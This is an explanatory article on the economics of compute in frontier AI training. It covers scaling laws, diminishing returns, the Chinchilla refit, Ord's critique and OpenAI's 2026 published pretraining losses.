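# Returns to successive frontier AI training runs and datacenter buildouts

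## What counts as a return on compute

Returns on compute are the gains an AI developer gets from the calculation it pays for. Compute is the amount of calculation used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have improved their models largely by using more compute. A frontier training run trains a model meant to be among the most capable at its release. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs for language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

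Spending has grown too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of compute at about $500 million for a current frontier run and $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Whether this spending is worthwhile depends a good deal on what counts as the return. A training run can add few test points per FLOP and still bring in a lot of revenue per dollar spent.

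### From money to revenue

Several steps connect spending on AI training to revenue. Money buys chips and the buildings and electricity to run them. Running the chips for weeks or months provides compute, which a training method applies to data to produce a model. Customers may then pay for the model's capability, meaning the tasks it can do and how reliably it does them. Each step has its own conversion rate, in its own units, and the overall return is the product of these rates. The overall return can therefore hold steady while the rate at one step falls, if the rate at another step rises enough to offset it.

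Some of the money never turns into new compute, or does so only years later. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital expenditure (spending on assets that last more than a year) by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, part of it for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. However, OpenAI has been getting considerably more compute from each watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the company's power capacity as about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a little over nine times as much. Its computing capacity rose about 17-fold over the same period.

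Returns on compute are also split between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A datacenter's owner earns its return as rent, which can be high even while the tenant loses money, as long as the tenant can keep paying. Datacenters also serve customers other than frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

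Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying those resources. He also argued that the value of such gains to society is "super-exponential". On this view, returns fall between compute and capability but rise between capability and value. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) also describes diminishing returns from compute to capability. In its model of next-token prediction on a fixed kind of data, the gains from raw compute shrink so much that even a company that scales exponentially faster than its rivals eventually has little advantage in capability. A small advantage could still be worth a great deal if customers pay much more for the best model. Altman has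 an obvious interest in believing that they will, and only revenue figures can show whether they do.

### Marginal and average return

"Return" can mean either the marginal return, which is the extra output from one more unit of input, or the average return, which is total output divided by total input. A company deciding whether to train a larger model needs the marginal return, because its decision can't change what it has already spent. An investor asking whether the whole venture has paid off needs the average return.

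To illustrate the marginal return, suppose a model trained on one unit of compute scores 40 points on a test, and every tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points.

| Compute (units) | Score | Gain on the row above | Extra units needed | Gain per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 45 | 5 | 9 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 50 | 5 | 90 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 55 | 5 | 900 | 0.0056 |

Growth is log-linear when the output rises by the same amount each time the input multiplies by the same factor. Here the score is $40 + 5\log_{10} C$, where $C$ is compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points, so the gain per added FLOP falls tenfold at every step. The slope is about $2.2/C$, so the marginal return is inversely proportional to the compute already in use. A doubling adds about 1.5 points at any starting level.

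Log-linear growth is a straight line on a chart whose horizontal axis multiplies by ten at each mark, and this choice of axis has caused a fair amount of confusion. OpenAI published two such charts with o1, its first reasoning model, plotting accuracy on difficult school mathematics against compute, with a caption saying that performance "smoothly improves". Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) reads the same lines as evidence of very serious diminishing returns. The two readings differ because OpenAI measured improvement per multiplication of compute, while Forethought measured it per unit of compute.

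Average returns are harder to interpret when the output is a test score. In the invented example, the average falls from 40 points per unit to 0.055, but the 40 depends on how many easy questions the test includes. Average returns in revenue don't have this problem, because dollars have a natural zero.

### Diminishing, sublinear, unprofitable, at an end

People who say that scaling "has stopped paying" may mean any of four things. Returns are diminishing if each added unit of input yields less output than the last, though total output still rises. They are sublinear if doubling the input yields less than double the output. They are unprofitable if the extra output is worth less than it costs. They have ended if more input adds no output.

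Diminishing and sublinear returns usually go together, but neither guarantees the other. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from old products and $2 more for every $1 it spends on compute. Its marginal return is constant, yet doubling its compute spending from $100 million to $200 million raises its revenue from $300 million to $500 million, which is less than double. Returns can also diminish without being sublinear. If a developer earns nothing until its model passes some threshold of reliability, then just beyond that threshold, doubling the compute may triple the revenue even though each further dollar earns a little less than the one before.

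Profit is a separate matter because it also depends on prices. Suppose a unit of compute in the table costs $10 million. The 50-point run then costs $900 million more than the 45-point run, and the 55-point run costs $9 billion more than the 50-point run. If customers will pay an extra $2 billion for the 50-point model, that run is a good investment despite its diminishing returns, leaving other costs aside. The 55-point run is a good investment only if it brings in over $9 billion in additional revenue. Revenue must grow tenfold with every 5 points for revenue per dollar of compute to hold steady.

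The dispute about profit is therefore about how steeply willingness to pay rises with capability, which training curves don't measure. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says that even shrinking performance gains may continue to justify rising costs, since a small improvement can unlock a valuable use. Forethought argues that if each extra dollar of spending earned more than the last, that would explain a market of few companies each investing as much as it can. But Bengio and colleagues consider the returns on investments of hundreds of billions of dollars uncertain, because many enterprises struggle to adopt AI systems successfully.

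Claims that returns have ended need the most evidence, but they often rest on a single test. CSET gives a projection in which a thousandfold increase in cost, from a billion dollars to a trillion, raises a model's pass rate on a test only from about 80 percent to 90 percent. This suggests that returns are nearly exhausted, but record pass rates had already exceeded both figures when CSET wrote, because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models. A test also can't measure progress beyond 100 percent, even if models keep improving.

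### Steady progress from an input that multiplies

Progress can stay steady from year to year despite diminishing returns, provided the input grows exponentially. If compute in the invented example grows fivefold a year, the score rises by 3.5 points every year, but each year's gain takes five times as many extra FLOP as the last. Real models have followed something like this pattern. Forethought estimates that training compute grew about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and about 70-fold again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and users could plainly see both leaps. Progress over time was impressive, but progress per unit of resources was probably getting worse on most measures.

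Annual gains stay steady only while compute keeps multiplying by the same factor each year. If growth in the example drops from fivefold to twofold a year, the annual gain drops from 3.5 points to 1.5. If the developer instead adds the same amount each year, going from 100 units to 200, 300 and 400, the gains shrink from 1.5 points to 0.9 and then 0.6, even though spending is still rising. This is why the supply of capital matters so much to forecasts of AI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says that recent growth rates in compute require exponentially increasing amounts of capital.

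Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this reasoning into a forecast. Their output is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also take compute. With $g$ for a yearly growth rate, their result is

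$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma\,(g_{\text{training}} + r\,g_{\text{experiments}})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1 percent more training compute with the algorithms held fixed, and $r$ measures how strongly growth in experiments improves algorithms. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

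To check that $\gamma$ is roughly constant, they compared models of different sizes within two openly available families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the training method barely changes. The log of the horizon rose almost linearly with the log of compute over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, possibly because Llama models of every size were trained on the same text, so the ratio of training data to model size changed along the line. Correcting for this improved the fit. They do not consider two families conclusive. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they found that models would reach month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay was seven years.

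The weak point is the assumption that compute alone limits research on algorithms. If human researchers matter as much, or if AI systems come to do the research, algorithms could keep improving while spending slows, and the delays would shrink. The paper explicitly rules out such a runaway. In its data, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. If output is measured by task length, returns over time were therefore hardly sublinear, though this includes the gains from better algorithms.

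### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

A developer can use compute for three things: pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. Pretraining is the first and usually largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of text or code. The result is called the base model. In RL, the model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did. Inference is running the trained model, including generating any tokens it uses to reason before it answers.

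A developer pays once for an improvement from pretraining or RL, and every later answer benefits. An improvement from longer reasoning costs money again with each question, so its return depends on how much each answer is worth. The categories overlap, though, because RL consists largely of inference, in which the model writes out attempts to be scored. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, therefore assume that chips reach a smaller fraction of their peak speed in RL than in pretraining, which means a dollar spent on RL buys fewer FLOP.

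Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about equally between inference and research and development. Only a small part of the research share goes into the runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu put that part at 9.6 percent of research compute spending for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent for its compatriot MiniMax. Experiments, the generation of training data and models that never reached the public took the rest. Anyone who divides OpenAI's gain in capability by the cost of its final runs alone will overstate the return on its research compute about tenfold. (These are shares of dollars. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the gap in FLOP is probably smaller.)

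Much of that experimentation aims to improve algorithmic efficiency, the capability a method gets from a given amount of compute. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that it improves two- to sixfold a year. These gains make the return on compute hard to isolate in all three uses. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but beat it on a range of benchmarks, so comparing them by compute alone would give a negative return. For inference, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

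Researchers handle this by using effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Forethought uses growth rates of fourfold a year for compute and threefold for efficiency, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. In the invented example, that growth adds 5.4 points a year. Someone who counted only the growth in compute would calculate a gain of 9 points per tenfold increase, when the true figure is 5.

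Better algorithms alone do not eliminate diminishing returns. After a threefold gain in efficiency, every score in the table takes a third of the compute it did before, but the next 5 points still take ten times as much compute as the last 5. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) concludes that the physical resources needed for each further step keep growing unless efficiency improves as fast as the compute requirement rises. Isolating the effect of compute requires holding the method fixed and varying only the scale, as Whitfill and colleagues did with Llama and Qwen. Outsiders can rarely do this for frontier models, because a new model tends to arrive with a new method.

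## The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

A team at OpenAI published early experiments of this kind in 2020, and a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did so in 2022. Each trained many language models that differed mainly in scale, then fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results. Most later claims about returns on compute derive from these two formulas, although both are based on models much smaller than today's and cover only pretraining.

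The output in both cases is the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. The error on each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. At a loss of 2, the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 13.5 percent.

### OpenAI's power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. (They left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary.) The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and its size ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Scale did, and the loss followed a power law in each of the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$ and the compute $C$, as long as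 the other two were not holding the model back:

$$L \propto N^{-0.076}, \qquad L \propto D^{-0.095}, \qquad L \propto C^{-0.050}$$

In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whatever the input's starting value. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and increasing compute tenfold multiplies it by 0.89.

Taken literally, these formulas let the loss fall to zero, which is impossible because many sentences have several reasonable next words. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to level off and found a sign of where. Their recipe for efficient training added text so slowly that the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two predictions cross at roughly $10^4$ petaflop-days (about $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP) and a loss of 1.7, though the team warned that these values could be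 off by an order of magnitude either way. Forethought's figure for GPT-4, $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, is more than 20 times that amount of compute, so frontier models left the range of the 2020 law some years ago.

### Chinchilla and the split between size and data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways: from the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, from models of many sizes trained at nine fixed compute budgets, and from a formula fitted to the final losses.

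All three methods suggested that model size and training data should grow in nearly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens, and developers had largely followed them. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters and about one training token per parameter. To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test.

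Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons for the disagreement. Most of the 2020 models were very small, and the 2020 team had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. (The learning rate is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run.) A short run with a schedule meant for a long one ends with the rate still high, so training on little text looked less effective than it was. But later experiments reproduced the 2022 split without carefully lowering the learning rate, so the schedule probably mattered less than Hoffmann and colleagues thought.

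*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers often deliberately use far more tokens per parameter because a smaller model costs less to run. A developer with many customers can accept a worse return on training compute in exchange for cheaper inference.

### How the loss depends on compute

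The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has three terms:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on only $D$ tokens. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that compute can remove. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the size of the terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The published values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

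Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes $C \approx 6ND$ FLOP. Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter for each token. For Chinchilla, the formula gives $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

With $C$ fixed, more parameters mean fewer tokens, since $D = C/(6N)$. The reducible loss $R$ then depends on $N$ alone:

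$$R = A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

As $N$ grows, the model term falls and the data term rises. The best split is where a small change in $N$ makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to $N$ is zero. After multiplying through by $N$, the condition is

$$\alpha A N^{-\alpha} = \beta B D^{-\beta}$$

At the best split, then, the two terms stay in a fixed ratio, and neither model size nor data falls behind. Substituting $D = C/(6N)$ once more and solving for $N$ gives

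$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Raising $N_{\text{best}}$ to the power $-\alpha$ and $D_{\text{best}}$ to the power $-\beta$ produces the same exponent both times, so the whole reducible loss follows a single power law in compute:

$$R \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The published exponents give a compute exponent of $0.34 \times 0.28 / 0.62 \approx 0.154$. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30 percent, since $10^{-0.154} \approx 0.70$.

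### The corrected fit

The published formula disagreed with the rest of the 2022 paper. For a model of Chinchilla's size, it recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods recommended 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found out why in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). DeepMind had not released its data, so they recovered data for 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the color. They then refitted the formula and got $E = 1.82$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

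The original fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values it was minimizing so small that it stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this. The same fault produced an implausibly narrow margin of error, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the printed paper added further error. The corrected formula recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods, but it was fitted to reconstructed data and leaves out five runs that fitted badly.

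The correction raises the compute exponent to about 0.178, so the reducible loss falls somewhat faster with compute than the 2022 paper implied. It also raises the estimated irreducible loss, which leaves less loss for compute to reduce.

| Fit | What shrinks | Exponent | Removed by 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Whole loss | 0.050 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
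| Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss above 1.69 | 0.154 | 30% | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss above 1.82 | 0.178 | 34% | about 50 times |

On the corrected fit, a model like Chinchilla has a loss of about 1.97. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 1.92, and a hundred times lowers it to 1.89. These returns are worse than log-linear, because each tenfold increase removes about a third less loss than the one before. The marginal return per FLOP falls about 15-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with tenfold in a log-linear relationship.

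### The Scaling Paradox

*The Scaling Paradox*, which the philosopher Toby Ord wrote for Forethought, accepts that the scaling laws hold well but argues that they describe very poor returns. Much of the argument concerns OpenAI's 2020 charts, in which the loss falls in a straight line from one corner to the other. Both axes are logarithmic and cropped to fit the data, so only the numbers on the axes, not the steepness of the line, show how large the returns are. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-1}$ petaflop-days. An exponent of 0.05 gives about the same factor, since halving the loss then requires doubling the compute 20 times.

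Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Compute then has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, parameters as the 13th and data as the 11th. Computer scientists roughly count a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power rather than exponentially. But the powers they meet in practice are rarely above 3, and Ord argues that they would rarely call a problem tractable if those resources grew as the 11th, 13th or 20th power. In Ord's view the 2022 paper's results are worse still, because its curve of loss against compute bends on logarithmic axes, so improvement takes even more compute than a power law predicts. The scaling laws impressed people such as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, because there was so much room to spend more. A big company could afford even thousands of times the compute of the largest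 experiment so far.

Every fit shows diminishing returns, and Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that power laws imply them. But the factor of a million depends on two choices that the data do not determine. One is to measure accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss. Perplexity, $e^L$, is just as standard a measure and gives the number of equally likely tokens that the model is in effect choosing between. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, perplexity falls from about 400 to 20, so by that measure a million times the compute produced a 20-fold improvement instead of a twofold one.

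If the loss is instead measured from zero, another halving, from 3 to 1.5, would take it below 1.7, where the 2020 team expected its trend to end, so no amount of compute would achieve it. If only the reducible loss counts, halving it takes about 50 times the compute on the corrected fit. The irreducible loss also explains at least some of the bend in the 2022 curve, because adding a constant to a falling power law flattens the total on logarithmic axes even if the reducible part stays on a straight line. Ord's conclusion still holds with this much smaller multiple, since fifty times is a large increase in compute and halving the reducible loss three times would take more than 100,000 times the compute.

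### Small losses and large skills

A more basic reply to Ord is that customers pay for working code and correct answers rather than for lower loss, and a small fall in loss might produce much more of both. Kaplan and colleagues raised this possibility in 2020, writing that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Ord also allows that the value of AI systems may grow much faster than the technical measures.

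This could happen because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them are routine. Suppose that one token in a hundred decides whether an answer is right, and that a better model raises the probability of the correct token at those points from 10 to 90 percent. The loss on those tokens falls by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, but the average falls by only 0.022, or about 1 percent if the loss was 2.

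On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 7.75 for Gopher to 7.16 for Chinchilla, a 4 percent fall in loss. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, rose from 60.0 to 67.6 percent. Across 62 varied tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it rose from 54.4 to 65.1 percent. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, possibly including some of the Wikipedia test articles, so the true fall in loss may have been smaller.

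The two models used about the same compute, but the scaling laws give a rough estimate of how much more compute the improvement would otherwise have required. With Kaplan's exponent, a 4 percent fall in loss takes about 2.2 times the compute. The corrected 2022 formula also gives a little over twice the compute for the gap between the two models. Gaining seven or eight points on a broad exam for roughly twice the compute is a far better return than one would expect from "a million times the compute to halve the loss".

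One pair of models can't establish a general rate at which lower loss turns into skill, and this pair suggests that there isn't one. The same improvement in loss came with gains of more than 10 points on reading-comprehension exams, 1.6 points on a test of completing everyday scenarios, and nothing on a test of physical common sense, where both models scored 81.8 percent. Chinchilla did worse in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. The two models also differed in their training algorithm and mix of training text, so the loss may not explain the whole gain. The reply does show that a slow fall in loss needn't mean a slow gain in skill. It doesn't show that skill will keep rising quickly as the remaining loss shrinks, and showing that would take evidence from benchmarks.

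Ord's argument also has little bearing on monetary cost. Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the $C$ in a scaling law is best understood as "logical compute", the work the model requires, abstracted from many details of how machines carry it out. On that reading, the law gives the number of operations needed for the next improvement, and the cost of those operations depends on chips and software.

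In June 2026 the AI researcher Lilian Weng, in *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, described the laws as fundamentally about "how to allocate precious compute optimally" between model size and data. A developer faces that question after deciding how much to spend. Ord asks whether the developer should spend that much, and the formulas provide only half of the answer.

### What a power law cannot show

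Nobody has observed the loss floor in the 2022 formula. Researchers infer it by extending the fitted curve to models of infinite size, and modest changes in the fit move the floor by a large amount relative to the loss remaining above it. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor in the published fit and 0.16 above it in the corrected one, so the two fits differ by more than a third on the most that further scaling could reduce the loss of a model of that kind. The 2020 formula had no floor and still matched its data over several orders of magnitude, so a good match within the tested range is weak evidence about what lies beyond it.

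Researchers often assume the form of the curve before they fit it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that 45 of them described their trends with a power law, and that most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. No accepted theory determines the form, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust their laws. Extrapolation also carries over poorly to new designs. Both teams fitted dense networks, which use every parameter for every token. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, often depart from the traditional patterns.

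The formula also counts every token in $D$ equally, whether it comes from a textbook or from spam, so the fitted constants absorb any effect of text quality. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on computer code and found nearly the same best split between parameters and tokens. But they suspected that larger datasets would help only if the text was good, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which better text shifted the best split towards larger models. A developer that improves its data can therefore move to a different curve, and an outsider who sees only the compute and the loss will credit the gain to scale. The 2022 formula also assumes that nearly all the text is new to the model. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a best-split model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, so a shortage of text could end the trend before the loss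 nears its floor.

Finally, loss figures are not always comparable, because they depend on the type of text. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on code and 1.11 on a set of mathematics problems. Loss per token also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens, since longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions. Kaplan and colleagues warned that this dependence left some of their constants without fundamental meaning. Two developers that each report a loss of 1.9 may have models of quite different quality, and a comparison between generations of models works only if the developer measures them all on the same text in the same units.

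## OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It charts the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 (the basis of the original ChatGPT) on a single body of code. The loss hardly changed from 2023 to late 2025, then fell steeply in 2026. During the flat years OpenAI trained one much larger model and followed it with a smaller one, and many people concluded that pretraining had stopped yielding improvements.

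### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known inside the company as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A month later Ilya Sutskever, who had by then left OpenAI, gave a keynote at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. In a podcast that Timothy B. Lee published as *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, the policy writer Dean Ball said Sutskever had argued that the era of pretraining was ending because developers had run out of internet text. Lambert, who leads post-training (the stages after pretraining, including RL) at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, corrected him slightly, noting that Sutskever had said pretraining "as we know it" was ending.

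In the report about Orion, a large increase in compute had apparently produced a disappointing gain in capability, whereas Sutskever was talking about the supply of text, an input to training. Without more text, the data term of the 2022 formula stops shrinking. A developer limited to 15 trillion tokens, for example, would keep about 0.08 of reducible loss that no larger model could remove. Returns on compute would then fall faster than the scaling law predicts because of the shortage of text, but a developer that found or generated more good text could restore the predicted returns.

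Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, was also a smaller step up in compute than GPT-4 had been. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote at the time that each increase of 0.5 in the version number had meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-4 had used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. If returns are log-linear, a tenfold increase brings only a little over half the gain of a 70-fold increase, so GPT-4.5 would have looked disappointing beside GPT-4 even if returns per doubling had not changed.

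### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as investments

GPT-4.5 was expensive to run as well as to train. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times its price for GPT-4o, and announced within two months that it would withdraw the model from its API. GPT-5 followed in August 2025 at $1.25 per million. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, after a long series of OpenAI flagships that each used more than the last.

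This choice makes sense if the next unit of compute improved the model more in RL than in pretraining. Suppose a developer has used 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 unit on RL, and each tenfold increase in either adds 5 points to a test. Adding nine units to RL multiplies its compute by ten and adds 5 points, while adding them to pretraining raises its compute by 9 percent and adds about 0.2 points. Returns diminish in the same way for both, but RL gains more because the developer has used much less compute on it so far.

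A larger base model also needs more compute for each RL attempt and each answer to a customer. A company with limited chips and impatient competitors could therefore get a better product sooner by doing more RL on a smaller base model.

This advantage shrinks as the developer puts more compute into RL. In the example, once RL and pretraining have the same amount of compute, an extra unit is equally useful in either, and the developer then does best by expanding both together. OpenAI's decision to train GPT-5 on less compute is therefore weak evidence that pretraining had stopped working. It suggests that the company expected more from spending its next dollar elsewhere. By this reasoning, large pretraining runs should have returned once RL compute had caught up. The losses published in 2026 are at least consistent with that.

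### The published losses

OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki published the figures to support a safety proposal, under which developers would agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models better.

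The essay's text gives approximate losses for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. The more exact figures for recent models are values the press read off the essay's chart, so their last digit is not very reliable. Each probability in the table is the geometric mean probability of the correct next token implied by the model's loss.

| Base model | Loss | Implied probability | Origin of the figure |
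|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | OpenAI's text |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | OpenAI's text |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.871 | 42% | Press reading of the chart |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.761 | 47% | Press reading of the chart |
| Unreleased model | 0.732 | 48% | Press reading of the chart |

The reading for GPT-6.2 agrees with the loss of about 0.76 that the text gives for the unnamed model that made the mathematical breakthroughs. These losses cannot be compared with Chinchilla's 1.97, which was for ordinary text.

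Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. He also reads GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 as having about the same loss. If that is right, OpenAI's regular models took until 2026 to match the loss GPT-4.5 reached in early 2025. Pretraining on a much larger scale did improve prediction, then, but OpenAI soon stopped selling the resulting model to developers.

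Pretraining research may also have progressed while the line stayed flat. A developer that reaches GPT-4's loss with a tenth of the compute, in a model that costs a tenth as much to run, has made a great deal of progress, but that progress shows up in the price rather than on a chart of loss by model.

Then the loss fell by 0.11 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-6.2, more than the 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and less to automation, although it says that AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. This explanation doesn't separate research from compute, and the return on compute depends on how much of the fall came from each.

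### From loss to mathematics

Pachocki argues for watching the loss because new abilities have appeared as it fell. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in written steps, which led OpenAI to train its later reasoning models. Models with a loss below 0.8 showed what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and it began to get important results, one after another, once it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76.

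In this account, as the loss fell 0.15 from GPT-4's level, the models went from calculating unreliably to producing original mathematics. That fall raises the typical probability of the right token from 40 to 47 percent. The account would support the reply to Ord that small drops in loss can hide large gains in skill. But Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at those levels of loss. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 and says he doesn't know what they will be.

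Mowshowitz accepts the account of what happened but doubts that it shows what caused the breakthrough. Nearly everything about the models improved over time, so loss and mathematical ability would have improved together even if something other than the base model was responsible. A better test would be to give base models with different losses the same post-training and compare their mathematical ability. Only OpenAI could run that experiment, and it would be expensive.

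### How much compute the 2026 fall represents

Scaling laws link loss to compute, so one could convert the fall in loss from 0.871 to 0.761 into a multiple of effective compute if the lowest achievable loss were known. That floor depends on how much of OpenAI's code is inherently unpredictable, which OpenAI says it does not know. It expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, and smaller falls to represent larger leaps in intelligence.

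If the reducible loss shrinks as $C^{-0.154}$, the exponent from the published 2022 fit, and the floor is $F$, then a fall from $L_1$ to $L_2$ takes this multiple of effective compute:

$$M = \left(\frac{L_1 - F}{L_2 - F}\right)^{1/0.154}$$

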